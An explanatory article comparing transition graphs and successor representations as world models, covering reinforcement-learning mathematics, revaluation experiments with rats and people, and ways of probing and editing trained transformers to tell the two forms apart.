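# Predictive maps and explicit graphs as world models in brains and AI systems

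## Two ways of storing an environment

A world model is what a system has stored about the layout of its environment and how that environment changes. The system may be a rat that has wandered through a maze, a commuter who knows the London Underground, or a neural network that has learned from records of other people's journeys. One kind of world model is a transition graph, which records single steps. Its nodes are the states of the environment, and an edge joins two states when some action leads directly from one to the other. The commuter's transition graph would include the fact that St Paul's is the next stop westbound from Bank. Another kind is a predictive map, which describes each state by the states that tend to follow it over a long stretch of time, given how the system usually behaves. It would include the fact that the commuter usually reaches Oxford Circus within a few stops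 of Bank.

In a familiar and stable place, the two forms can support the same behaviour, but they lead to different behaviour when a route closes. The form of storage also matters to an overseer, a person or tool that inspects an AI system's plans or goals to check them, because finding single steps inside a system is different from finding long-run expectations.

### From Tolman's rats to Dayan's matrix

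The idea that animals carry a map of their surroundings goes back to the American psychologist Edward Tolman, who named it in his 1948 paper "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men". Much of his case rested on latent learning, learning that shows up in behaviour only later, when there is a reason to use it. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) describes maze experiments in which rats first explored without finding food and made no visible progress at avoiding the dead ends. Between 3 and 11 days later, the experimenters put food at the goal. The rats then had a clear advantage over animals that had found food there from the start but had never explored the maze beforehand. They had evidently learned something about the layout without being rewarded for it.

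Many readers take the 1948 paper as Tolman's break with behaviourism, the school that explained behaviour through stimulus and response. Delmore, in *Re-Charting Tolman’s Cognitive Maps*, argues that this interpretation reads later psychology into the paper, and that Tolman was continuing an old dispute among behaviourists. Whichever reading is right, latent learning does not establish the map's format, because a rat could pass the test with a graph of single steps or with a predictive map.

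The standard predictive map, the successor representation (SR), comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. Dayan (1993) introduced it in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* to determine how an agent should generalise what it learns about one state to others. The SR treats two states as similar when similar states follow them. Two spots on either side of a wall may be a few centimetres apart and still have little in common, because a rat starting from one will spend its next minute somewhere quite different from a rat starting from the other.

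### States, policies and values

A state s is a situation the agent can be in, such as one square of a maze. An action a is something it can do there. The environment determines the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. A table of these probabilities represents a transition graph, in which each entry above zero is an edge labelled by its action. A reward is a number the agent receives, and r(s) is the average reward in state s.

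A policy, π(a | s), is the rule by which the agent chooses actions: it gives the probability of each action in each state. Averaging the environment's probabilities over the policy yields the one-step transition matrix

T(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a),

the probability that an agent following this policy will be in s′ one step after s. The averaging strips off the action labels. T describes where the agent does go, and an exit that the policy never takes has no entry in it.

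The value V(s) of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards under its policy, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less: a reward k steps ahead counts for γᵏ of its size. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that lies two steps away adds 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 to the value of the present state. Values obey a simple recursion, the Bellman equation. The value of a state equals the reward there plus γ times the average value of the next state:

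V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ T(s, s′) V(s′), summing over s′.

### Planning step by step, and what it costs

An agent that has stored a transition graph and the rewards can compute values when it needs them, which researchers call model-based planning. It starts at its current state, follows each edge to a next state, notes the reward there, and repeats this from each new state to some depth. It then adds up the discounted rewards along each path and takes the first step of the path with the highest total.

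Planning this way takes a lot of computation because there are so many possible paths. With four possible moves at every square, looking ten steps ahead means considering 4¹⁰ action sequences, a little over a million. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) note in their review *Predictive representations* that the number of simulated runs an agent needs for this kind of estimate grows exponentially with the length of the runs. A method called value iteration avoids retracing shared stretches of path. It keeps one number per state and repeatedly updates it to the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted future value that any action offers. Each sweep through the states still takes on the order of |A| × |S|² operations, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states, so a maze of 1,000 squares with four moves needs about four million operations per sweep. Tree search works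 outwards from the current state only and can use learned estimates of value to decide which branches to explore, which is how strong Go programs have made planning practical. All this computation makes the agent flexible. If a corridor closes, the agent deletes one edge, and every later plan takes the closure into account.

At the other extreme, an agent can store the values alone and throw the layout away. It then needs a way to learn values without a graph, and Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, supplied one. Temporal-difference (TD) learning does not wait for the final outcome of a run. After each step from s to s′ it compares the old prediction for s with a slightly better-informed one, made of the reward just received and the prediction for s′:

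V(s) ← V(s) + η [r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)].

The learning rate η, between 0 and 1, sets how far the stored number moves. Choosing now takes little computation, because the agent only compares stored numbers. But each number combines the layout with the rewards, and the agent cannot separate them. When the food moves, the values stay wrong until the agent relearns them by walking the routes again. This is model-free learning, and a purely model-free rat should gain nothing from exploring an empty maze.

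### The successor representation

Like a graph, the SR stores the layout separately from the rewards, but it stores the layout as long-run predictions of state visits. It is a matrix M with a row and a column for every state. The entry M(s, s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ by an agent that starts in s and follows its policy. A visit now counts as 1, a visit one step later as γ, and a visit two steps later as γ².

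The link to the one-step matrix is exact. Multiplying T by itself gives T², whose entries are the probabilities of being in each state two steps later; T³ does the same for three steps. Adding them up with their discounts gives

M = I + γT + γ²T² + γ³T³ + … = (I − γT)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix, which accounts for the visit the agent is making already. The second equality is the matrix version of the school formula 1 + x + x² + … = 1/(1 − x). To check it, multiply the series by (I − γT): every term except I cancels. As Gershman, Moore and colleagues (2012), in *The Successor Representation and Temporal Context*, point out, this is essentially the "fundamental matrix" that mathematicians already used in the theory of Markov chains.

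Value now takes a single multiplication:

V = M r.

To find a state's value, the agent takes that state's row of M, multiplies each expected number of visits by the reward in the state visited, and adds up the results. The agent already did the looking ahead while it was learning M. But M can take much more storage than a graph. It has |S|² entries, which is a million for a maze of 1,000 squares, while a graph with four exits per square has at most 4,000 edges.

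Published formulas start the count at different states, which changes the numbers. Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman, in *Design Principles of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, start at the present state, as the formula above does. Carvalho and colleagues, like Gershman and colleagues in 2012, start at the next state, so a visit one step ahead counts as 1. The two matrices contain the same information, because the first equals I plus γ times the second.

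M always depends on the agent's policy. Bono, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays*, give the example of an animal that only runs from left to right along a track of four sections. Its SR has a positive entry from the first section to the fourth and a zero from the fourth to the first, although the distance is the same both ways. The review by Carvalho and colleagues compares two policies in the same maze. Under a random policy, the entry from the agent's square to one neighbouring square is 5.97, because the agent keeps returning to it, while the entry for a square on the way to the goal is 0.16. Under the best policy, the entry for the square on the way to the goal rises to 0.66, and the entries for squares off the shortest path drop to zero.

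An agent could learn T first and then compute M from it, but it can also learn M directly by temporal differences. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, set out the rule. After a step from s to s′, the agent adjusts the whole of row s:

M(s, ·) ← M(s, ·) + η [1ₛ + γM(s′, ·) − M(s, ·)].

Here M(s, ·) means row s, and 1ₛ is a row with a 1 in the column for s and zeros elsewhere. As with values, what the agent can expect from s should equal the present visit to s plus a discounted copy of what it can expect from s′. The bracketed term is the difference between this target and the current row s, and the update removes part of that difference. The update changes only row s, so the rows of states that lead to s stay the same until the agent passes through those states again.

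### Two chains

A small example environment has six states in two chains, 1→3→5 and 2→4→6. The agent makes no choices, and each run ends at state 5 or state 6. State 5 gives a reward of 10, state 6 gives a reward of 1, and the other states give none. The discount factor is 0.9.

Suppose the agent starts with M equal to the identity matrix, so that each state predicts only itself, and uses a learning rate of 1. On its first run down the upper chain, the step from 1 to 3 changes row 1 to (1, 0, 0.9, 0, 0, 0). State 3 now appears in the row for state 1, but state 5 does not, because row 3 has no entry for it yet. The step from 3 to 5 changes row 3 to (0, 0, 1, 0, 0.9, 0). On the second run, the step from 1 to 3 copies the improved row 3 back with a discount, and row 1 becomes

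(1, 0, 0.9, 0, 0.81, 0).

So M(1,5) = 0.81, which is γ². Two runs down the lower chain also give M(2,6) = 0.81. With a smaller learning rate, such as the 0.1 that Stachenfeld and colleagues use in most of their simulations, the values approach the same limits over many runs. Multiplying by the rewards gives V(1) = 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 and V(2) = 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. The agent should therefore pick state 1 if it can choose where to start.

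Suppose the rewards are swapped, so that state 5 gives 1 and state 6 gives 10, and the agent learns this by visiting only those two states. This is called reward revaluation. The agent updates two entries of r and leaves M unchanged because the routes are the same. Multiplying M by r again gives the correct values, V(1) = 0.81 and V(2) = 8.1, even though the agent has not visited states 1 to 4 since the swap.

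In transition revaluation, the rewards return to their original values and the routes change. State 3 now leads to 6, and state 4 leads to 5. The agent starts at 3 or 4 and experiences only the new steps. Row 3 becomes (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0.9), so V(3) correctly falls from 9 to 0.9. But row 1 still has 0.81 in the column for state 5 and nothing in the column for state 6, so the SR still gives V(1) = 8.1, although the true value is now 0.81. State 2 has the opposite error, and the agent would choose the wrong starting point. Versions of TD learning that keep a fading trace of recently visited states, and update their rows too, do not fix this, because an agent that starts at 3 has no trace of 1.

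A planner with a transition graph replaces the edge 3→5 with 3→6 and the edge 4→6 with 4→5. Looking ahead from state 1, it goes through state 3 to state 6 and finds a reward of 1 two steps away, worth 0.81 after discounting. The table also includes an agent that has stored only values.

| Situation | True V(1) and V(2) | Planner on the updated graph | SR | Stored values only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
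| Original | 8.1 and 0.81 | 8.1 and 0.81 | 8.1 and 0.81 | 8.1 and 0.81 |
| Rewards swapped | 0.81 and 8.1 | 0.81 and 8.1 | 0.81 and 8.1 | 8.1 and 0.81 |
| Routes rewired | 0.81 and 8.1 | 0.81 and 8.1 | 8.1 and 0.81 | 8.1 and 0.81 |

Momennejad and colleagues tested human participants with this design in 2017, placing $10 and $1 at the ends of the chains, and *Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences* (2019) uses it again in simulation. Russek and colleagues observe that Tolman's tasks divide in the same way. Adding food to a maze the rat already knows changes the reward, while putting a barrier across a familiar corridor, which forces a detour, changes the transitions. An SR agent that has met the barrier only from the square next to it will walk straight back towards it after returning to the start.

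The agent can repair this failure by walking from 1 to 3 once more. With a learning rate of 1, that step updates row 1 using the new row 3 and makes it correct. Replaying a remembered step from 1 to 3 while resting would make the same correction. But the agent would then be storing single steps alongside its predictive map, and a collection of single steps is a large part of a transition graph.

The success with swapped rewards also depends on the chains having no choices. With an added state 0, the agent can choose to go to 1 or 2. Before the swap it learned always to go to 1, so row 0 has an entry of 0.729 for state 5 and zero for state 6. After the swap the SR gives V(0) = 0.729, which is the correct value of the old policy, but the best policy from state 0 is now worth 7.29. The agent will still go to 2 if it compares the values of the neighbouring states before it moves, because rows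 1 and 2 are still correct. With several such choices in a row, one step of comparison may not be enough. Carvalho and colleagues describe the values an SR gives after a change of reward as a good first guess, usually better than the old values but not exact until the policy and its SR have been updated.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general survey, notes that the SR is also limited by its assumption of a finite set of separate states. A robot with a camera may never see exactly the same image twice, so a table with one row per image would be useless. Successor features, a later extension, predict how often the agent will encounter certain features, such as a doorway or food, instead of exact states.

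### Looking inside a trained network

Psychologists infer much of what rats and people have stored from the choices their subjects make. With an artificial network, researchers can also read and change the numbers inside. Many of the networks they study this way are transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which may be pieces of words, street turns or moves in a game. It passes the sequence through a stack of layers and produces a probability for each possible next token. At every position, it maintains a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it.

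A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen variable, such as the current location, from a network's internal activations. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain that information in a form the probe can extract, but the network may not use it. A causal intervention tests whether it does. For instance, in a transformer trained on the two original chains, a researcher could edit the residual stream at state 3 until the probe's output is state 4, run the remaining layers, and see whether the predicted next state changes from 5 to 6.

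## Where the two forms coincide and which tests tell them apart

Finding a map inside a system does not show whether it is stored as a graph or as an SR. A researcher who probes a network trained on the two chains might find that its activations at state 1 identify state 3 as the next state. That result could come from an edge in a transition graph or from the SR's row for state 1, where the 0.9 for state 3 is the largest number after state 1's own entry and a probe could learn to pick it out. It is just as easy to mistake a graph for an SR. A system that stores only single steps can chain them together as it works, and a probe will then find long-run predictions that the system has not stored.

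### Recovering single steps from a predictive map

The SR is M = (I − γT)⁻¹. Inverting both sides gives M⁻¹ = I − γT, and rearranging gives

T = (I − M⁻¹)/γ.

A complete SR therefore contains the one-step matrix for its policy. On the chain 1→3→5, with γ = 0.9, M has an entry of 0.9 for each single step and 0.81 for the two steps from 1 to 5. Its inverse has −0.9 for each single step and 0 from 1 to 5, so the formula gives a probability of 1 for each single step and 0 for a direct jump from 1 to 5.

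This works only if every row of M is up to date. After the routes in the two chains change, an SR agent that has restarted from state 3 has a correct row 3 but an outdated row 1. Applying the formula to that matrix gives a "probability" of 0.9 for a direct step from 1 to 5 and −0.9 for one from 1 to 6. Probabilities can't be negative, so the matrix is not the SR of any policy. This would be a useful check if a researcher could read a whole matrix out of a system. A matrix computed afresh from stored steps will always pass, while one learned row by row can fail for some time after a local change.

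Even a perfect T lacks the full transition graph's action labels and any transitions that the policy never takes. M lacks them too, so they can't be calculated from either one.

An agent can keep the action labels by giving each state-action pair its own row, as one of Russek and colleagues' algorithms does. The same inversion then gives the probability that (s, a) leads to (s′, a′), which is P(s′ | s, a) π(a′ | s′). Summing over a′ gives P(s′ | s, a), the labelled edge. The agent still has to try an action in a state before it can learn that pair's row, and with four actions the matrix has sixteen times as many entries as the ordinary SR.

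### Patterns that both forms share

The two forms are even harder to tell apart when researchers look for a map's overall shape instead of its individual entries, as they often do. An eigenvector of T is a list of numbers v, one for each state, that T only rescales, so Tv = λv, where λ is the eigenvalue. Multiplying by T replaces each state's number with the average number at the states that may come next. Most steps stay inside a room, so a pattern that is roughly +1 throughout one room and −1 throughout the next hardly changes, and its λ is close to 1. Patterns with finer detail usually have a smaller λ.

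Applying M to the same list gives

Mv = v + γλv + γ²λ²v + … = v/(1 − γλ).

If v is an eigenvector of the transition matrix T with eigenvalue λ, it is also an eigenvector of the successor representation (SR) matrix M, with eigenvalue 1/(1 − γλ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, an eigenvalue of 1 in T becomes 10 in M, and 0.5 becomes about 1.8. Compared with the coarsest pattern, a pattern with half the weight in T has less than a fifth of the weight in M. The SR therefore gives coarse structure more weight relative to fine detail than T does.

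A corridor of three squares, A–B–C, shows the effect. An agent walking at random moves from B to A or C with equal probability, and from A or C it always returns to B.

| Pattern over A, B and C | Eigenvalue in T | Eigenvalue in M (γ = 0.9) | Eigenvalue in the normalised Laplacian |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| (1, 0, −1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1, 1) | −1 | 0.53 | 2 |

In T, the alternating pattern in the bottom row has the same weight as the uniform one but the opposite sign, because every step takes the agent from an end to the middle or back. In M, it has about a nineteenth of the uniform pattern's weight. Values of λ of 1 and 0.9 become 10 and 5.3 in M, which are easy to tell apart, but values of 0.1 and 0 become 1.1 and 1. A little noise in a measured SR therefore hides the fine detail needed to recover single steps, and often that detail is what shows whether a particular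 door is open.

The last column of the table comes from graph theory. For an undirected graph, let W be the matrix with a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes, and let D be the diagonal matrix that holds each node's number of edges. A random walk on the graph has T = D⁻¹W. The normalised graph Laplacian, a standard tool for finding clusters in a graph, is L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2). Substituting W = DT turns this into

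L = I − D^(1/2) T D^(−1/2).

If Tv = λv, then u = D^(1/2)v satisfies Lu = (1 − λ)u. The Laplacian L therefore has the same eigenvectors as T and M, except that each node's entry is multiplied by the square root of its number of edges. In the corridor, (1, 1, 1) becomes (1, √2, 1), while (1, 0, −1) stays the same. The order of the eigenvalues also reverses, so the coarsest patterns have the largest eigenvalues in M and the smallest in L.

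Machado, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2017) formally prove this match in *Eigenoption Discovery through the Deep Successor Representation* and credit Stachenfeld and colleagues with first discussing it. They applied it in an agent that learned an SR, in some cases from the raw pixels of Atari games, and used the SR's eigenvectors as directions to explore. The agent in *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (Côté-Gauthier, Precup and Prémont-Schwarz, 2026) instead starts with eigenvectors from a graph of single steps. It multiplies each by 1/(1 − γλ), which gives it long-run predictions without a separate network to learn them.

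A spectral embedding uses a few of these eigenvectors as coordinates for the nodes, so that well-connected nodes lie close together. T, M and L all give the same coordinates, so finding them in a system is compatible with either form of storage. *Spectral Journey* (Cohen, Gromov and colleagues, 2025) found such embeddings in small transformers trained on shortest paths, and this result is also compatible with both forms. The relative sizes of the eigenvalues could in principle distinguish the two, but a network may stretch or shrink its internal directions for unrelated reasons.

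*Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) states the match with the Laplacian for a uniformly random policy in a symmetric and deterministic environment. One-way doors or a strong habit of turning left break the match, although T and M still share their eigenvectors. A small set of eigenvectors that captures the average over actions also may not capture the effect of each action. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues point out that in a maze with walls, going right and then up can lead somewhere different from going up and then right.

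The same mathematics appears in web search. PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's early search engine, scores pages by how often a random surfer who follows links would visit them. In the personalised version, the surfer follows a link with probability α and otherwise jumps back to a chosen starting page. *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* (Millidge, 2025) shows that these personalised scores are a rescaled SR. If α equals γ, the scores for starting page s are row s of M multiplied by (1 − γ), which makes them add up to 1. A search engine computes these scores from a stored list of links, so it derives a predictive map from an explicit graph.

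### What a probe can decode, what the system stores and what it uses

The same split can occur inside a neural network. In *Neural learning rules for generating flexible predictions and computing the successor representation* (2023), Fang, Aronov and colleagues compare two models of how a brain circuit might produce the SR. One is a recurrent network, in which neurons feed back into each other and the connection strengths store T. When the animal is in state s, the neuron for s becomes active and passes activity, scaled by γ, to the neurons for the next states, which pass it on in the same way. Each round adds one more term of the series I + γT + γ²T² + …, and the activity settles at row s of M. The other model has no feedback and stores M itself in the connections from its input neurons to its output neurons.

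A probe that reads the settled activity would find the same SR in both models, but their connections differ. In the recurrent network, γ scales the strength of the feedback and is separate from the connections, so lowering it immediately shortens the prediction horizon. The network without feedback would have to learn a new matrix to do the same. If a route changes, the recurrent network needs new connections only from the state where the change happened, and its settled activity is then correct for every starting state.

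It helps to distinguish what information a probe can decode from a system, what format the system stores it in, and whether the system uses it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, deal carefully with decoding and use. By their definition, a network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear probe, maps its internal activations to a simplified state of the world. To exclude trivial cases, they call the model "learned" only if an equally simple function could not read the same state from the network's input, and "emergent" only if no such function could read it from the output.

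The condition on outputs matters a great deal for maps. A network trained to predict the next state has to produce one-step probabilities, so finding them in its last layers is weak evidence of how it stores the environment. Finding long-run predictions in the same network would be more interesting, because the task does not directly require them.

Li and colleagues count a world model as used only if it causally affects the network's output. They describe a network that has a perfectly readable world model in one part of its activations but doesn't use it, because later layers take input only from the other part. As a positive example, they cite a network trained on Amazon reviews. Earlier researchers had found a single neuron in it that tracked whether the writer was pleased, and they could make the network write negative or positive text by fixing that neuron at different values.

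Their definition does not settle which format a network uses. It covers what it means to represent a state, such as the position of the pieces on a board, and they leave the effects of actions to future work. A network could meet all of their conditions for representing its current location whether it stores the connections between locations as a graph, a predictive map or a collection of rules of thumb.

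### Tests with different predictions

Behaviour during learning can affect the two forms differently. Imagine two rats that explore the same maze and try every corridor in both directions, but one spends most of its time near the place where food will later appear. Both could store the same graph of labelled actions, but their SRs would differ. In simulations by Menezes and colleagues, SR agents that explored without reward for 50 trials, each ending at the future goal, later learned the rewarded task faster than agents whose exploration was random or misdirected, or that had not explored at all. Part of this advantage may arise because the simulation also replayed the agent's stay at the goal in that condition but not in the random one. Sensitivity to past behaviour is evidence against a graph of labelled actions, but it cannot distinguish a stored M from a stored T, because T also depends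 on the policy.

The tests of direction and horizon have a similar weakness. The animal that only runs from left to right along its track has an asymmetric T as well as an asymmetric SR, whereas a graph of what each action does can include the way back if the animal knows it can turn round. The horizon test looks for activity that reflects distant states. On a fixed route with γ = 0.9, the SR still has an entry of 0.59 for a state five steps ahead, where T has zero. Such activity shows that the system makes long-run predictions, but the recurrent network of Fang and colleagues would also produce it. Timing can help tell the two apart, since a stored row is available at once and a chain of single steps takes several rounds to build up.

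Revaluation tests are more decisive, because some agents fail them whatever their settings. According to *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, researchers traditionally treated success after a change in either rewards or transitions as a sign of model-based learning. Russek and colleagues simulated agents that lie between a pure planner and a pure SR. They also added a third test, policy revaluation, in which a large new reward appears in a part of the maze that the agent has learned to avoid. The table shows which agents choose correctly on the first attempt, without walking the whole route again.

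| What the agent has to work with | Reward revaluation | Transition revaluation | Policy revaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values only | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| SR learned from its own steps | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| One-step probabilities and its old policy, from which it recomputes the SR | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| SR over state-action pairs, with enough replay of remembered steps | Passes | Passes | Passes |
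| Transition graph and full planning | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Success after a change of reward alone rules out very little. Success after a change of transitions rules out an SR that the agent updates only from direct experience, but an agent that passes all three tests may still be using an SR and updating it in the background by replaying remembered steps. Russek and colleagues gave their replaying agent 10,000 such steps in the policy test. They suggest limiting replay with shorter rests or a distracting task. Without replay, the agent passes only the reward test. Time pressure at the moment of choice should instead hurt a planner, which has to search, more than an agent that looks up a stored row of the SR.

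Good performance after reward changes combined with poor performance after transition changes, the usual signature of the SR, is not conclusive either. Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, designed a ten-state task with four kinds of revaluation and simulated the candidate strategies in it before analysing human behaviour. Neither a standard planner nor an agent with stored values produced the signature at any setting they tried, but a planner that learns about rewards faster than about transitions remains a possible explanation for it. The SR agents showed the pattern only when γ was low and failed every kind of revaluation when it was high, so an experimenter who doesn't simulate such a task first could easily miss an SR.

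A newly opened route is a harder test than a barrier across a familiar one. Suppose a rat finds a new gap in a wall while standing next to it. A planner adds one edge to its graph and can then head for the gap from anywhere in the maze. An SR agent may step through when it is beside the gap, but its rows for distant squares still describe the old routes. Recomputing the SR from single steps does not help if the agent still assumes its old policy, because that policy never goes through the gap.

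Artificial networks allow a test that no maze can offer, an edit to a single edge. Suppose a researcher changes where the steps out of state s lead, so that row s of T changes by some row of numbers δ. If M′ is the new SR, then

M′ − M = γ M(·, s) δM′,

where M(·, s) is the column of M for state s. Every state x has its row changed by the same numbers, δM′, multiplied by γM(x, s). The more often the agent expects to pass through s from x, the more its predictions change. In the two chains, sending state 3 to state 6 instead of state 5 moves 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of state 1's expected visits from 5 to 6, which is all of them.

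A network that stores a graph and searches ahead through it should show all of these changes after one small edit to a connection. In a network that stores M, changing the entry for the journey from 3 to 5 leaves the prediction from 1 to 5 unchanged, and the researcher would have to rewrite the row of every state that leads to 3. The edit has to be to a connection because most of the obvious interventions, like moving the network's current location from state 3 to state 4, test whether it uses the location and don't test how it stores the routes. Null results are also hard to interpret in transformers. As Li and colleagues point out, several layers may read from and write to the same information in the residual stream, so an edit at one layer can fail even when the network relies on what the researcher changed.

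## How people and rats respond when rewards or routes change

In 2017, Momennejad and colleagues gave the two-chain test to fifty-eight people, who each played twenty games. In every game they watched two sequences of three images, each ending in a reward, and rated which of the two starting images they preferred. They then saw sequences that began at the middle image. In some games the two rewards had been swapped, in others the last steps had been swapped, and in control games everything stayed the same. They then rated the starting images again, without having seen them since the change.

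People revised their ratings most after a change of reward. They revised them less after a change of route, but still far more than in the control games, where the ratings barely changed. An SR that people update only from direct experience can't explain this, because it predicts no revision after a change of route. A planner with an up-to-date graph can't explain the difference between the two revisions, because both changes altered the true values of the starting images by the same amount, so it should have revised its ratings equally. Adding stored values to the planner doesn't help, since those values reflect neither change and would shrink both revisions alike.

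A mixture of planner and SR produces the pattern, because both parts respond to new rewards but only the planner responds to new routes. Participants also took longer to answer after a change of route, as they might if they planned only when they needed to. They had learned the new routes as quickly as the new rewards, so the routes were probably not just harder to learn. In a second experiment, people chose their way through the rooms of a castle instead of rating images, and they again adapted better to new rewards than to new routes.

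### How replay repairs an outdated map

People could also partly succeed with new routes by correcting their SR between choices. Russek and colleagues worked out how this could happen by simulating three SR agents in grid mazes based on Tolman's.

The agent that learns its successor representation (SR) only from the steps it takes passes one test, latent learning, in which food appears in a maze it already knows. The agent that recomputes its SR from single-step transitions also finds its way around a new barrier, but it fails policy revaluation because its SR is still based on its old policy.

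The third agent, SR-Dyna, passes all three tests. It saves each step it takes as a state, an action and the next state. Between choices it replays saved steps, drawn at random with a preference for recent ones, and uses each to update one row of its SR. Favoring recent steps helps because replaying an old walk through a gap that has since closed would restore the outdated route. Each update assumes that in the next state the agent will take the action that now looks best given the current rewards, rather than repeat its old choice. Replay therefore updates the policy behind the SR as well as the routes, so the agent learns to head for the corner it used to avoid.

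The repair can take a lot of replay. Suppose a corridor has eleven squares, the last of its ten steps has changed, and the agent has already corrected the row for the tenth square. With a learning rate of 1, nine replayed steps in reverse order would carry the correction back to the start. If the agent instead draws at random from the ten current steps, each draw has a one in ten chance of being the step it needs next, so it needs about 90 draws on average.

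With too little replay, SR-Dyna still adapts to new rewards, but an agent that uses replay to update stored values directly fails all three tests. If people rely on replay, cutting their rest could therefore show whether they use it to update an SR or stored values. Less rest should make them worse at adapting to new rewards if they update values, but not if they update an SR.

### Newer experiments with people

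Musial and colleagues extended the 2017 design in a preregistered online experiment with 520 people. Half were high-risk drinkers, and half of each group did the task in a virtual bar instead of a virtual apartment. The 130 low-risk drinkers who collected cash in the apartment are the closest comparison with the earlier work. They adapted well to new rewards, but after a change of route they switched paths no more often than in the control condition, so they looked more like a pure SR agent than the 2017 participants had.

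The same people did just as well at policy revaluation, where a standard SR should fail. Musial and colleagues favor the explanation that participants used the SR of a random policy. The first four trials had made them take each of the four paths once, so a map built from those trials would weight every path equally. A large new reward on a path they later avoided would then still raise the value of the starting state, but a rewired connection would not. Because such a map describes the layout rather than the person's habits, it is close to a transition graph, except that it stores precomputed long-run predictions.

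The main rival to the SR explanation is a planner that learns new routes more slowly than new rewards. Musial and colleagues compared the two using the Bayesian information criterion, a measure of misfit that penalises extra parameters, so lower scores are better. Across all 520 people, the best model scored 125.8 and combined stored values with a random-policy SR that kept only a few possible goals. The rival planner, also combined with stored values, scored 130.9. However, the researchers chose these models after seeing the data, and they say that the results do not clearly distinguish the two explanations.

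Response times slightly favour the SR. Participants answered in 552 milliseconds on average after a change of route and 599 after a change of reward, which is hard to reconcile with a laborious search through new routes. The 2017 results showed the opposite pattern. Musial and colleagues suggest that planning through their larger environment may have required too much effort. Haste is less likely to explain the poor adaptation to new routes, because the main results were similar when participants gave slower, more deliberate ratings.

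Both experiments allow only a few test choices after each change, so it is hard to tell what strategy any one person is using. When a group adapts partly on average, each person may have adapted partly, or some may have adapted fully and others not at all. Kahn and Daw (2025), in *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models*, addressed this with a task that measures strategy from trial to trial. A hundred people repeatedly chose between two islands and then between two boats at the chosen island, each boat with its own chance of holding treasure. Between rounds of these choices, single boats visited the participant's home island, so people could learn that a boat had become better or worse without sailing to it.

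A planner values an island by its better boat, while an SR agent averages the values of the island's two boats, weighted by how often it has picked each one. The table shows the difference for someone who has picked the better boat at each island 90% of the time. The boats at island A pay off with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15, and those at island B with 0.675 and 0.325. The two boats at each island then swap probabilities, and the person learns the new values from the visiting boats.

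| | Planner, island A | Planner, island B | SR, island A | SR, island B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | 0.85 | 0.675 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| After the swap | 0.85 | 0.675 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

The planner stays with island A, while the SR agent moves to the worse island because its predictions assume it will choose the same options there as before. Kahn and Daw found that people mixed the two strategies in proportions that varied from person to person. People also relied less on the SR when their future states were less predictable, which makes its averages a poor guide.

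Kahn and Daw's participants carried old habits into their valuations, whereas those of Musial and colleagues apparently did not. The training may explain the difference, because the first group chose freely over 200 rounds, while the second had to try every path at the outset. If so, how closely a person's predictive map follows their habits may depend on how they learned the environment.

### Rats and people in the same maze

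In the studies described so far, people clicked through short sequences. In *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* (de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues, 2022), nine rats and 18 people had to find a hidden goal in a square arena of 100 removable sections. The rats walked through a real maze for chocolate milk, and the people explored a virtual copy through a headset for money. After both groups had trained in the open arena, the experimenters removed sections, leaving gaps neither species could cross. Each of the 25 layouts had ten trials, which started from different points and lasted up to 45 seconds.

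To compare strategies, the researchers made simulated agents follow the path that each rat or person had taken and calculated how probable each next move was under the agent's own values. The SR agent best explained 70% of the human trials and 60% of the rat trials. The agent that used only stored values did worst in both species. The planner was better than either species at reaching the goal in the first few trials of a new layout. Its overall success was the closest to that of the humans, so a comparison of success rates alone would have favoured it, but the SR agent matched their individual moves better.

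In the first five trials of a layout, people's routes were closer to the planner's, and in the last five they were closer to the SR agent's. People may plan while a place is new and then switch to stored predictions, which take less computation. But the later trials also needed longer and more complicated routes, so the change may not be due to experience alone.

This evidence differs from the revaluation tests because the animals walked through each new layout, so an SR agent could correct its map as it went. De Cothi and colleagues compared which agent's mistakes along the way were most like the animals'. They tested only three basic agents and left out an SR agent with replay and a mixture of SR and planning, either of which might have fitted better.

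Older experiments reviewed by Menezes and colleagues show that how rats explore affects what they learn. Karn and Munn let two groups explore an unrewarded maze for the same length of time. Rats whose trials always ended at the future food location later learned faster than rats removed from arbitrary places, which in turn learned faster than rats that hadn't explored. Sutherland and Linggard repeatedly exposed some rats to a platform in the wrong part of a water maze before any training. When training began, these rats were slower to find the correct platform than rats new to the pool, but they soon overtook the newcomers once they had learned where it was. Either an SR that leans towards the old location or a graph with the platform in the wrong place would produce the early delay.

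### Detours, shortcuts and simplified plans

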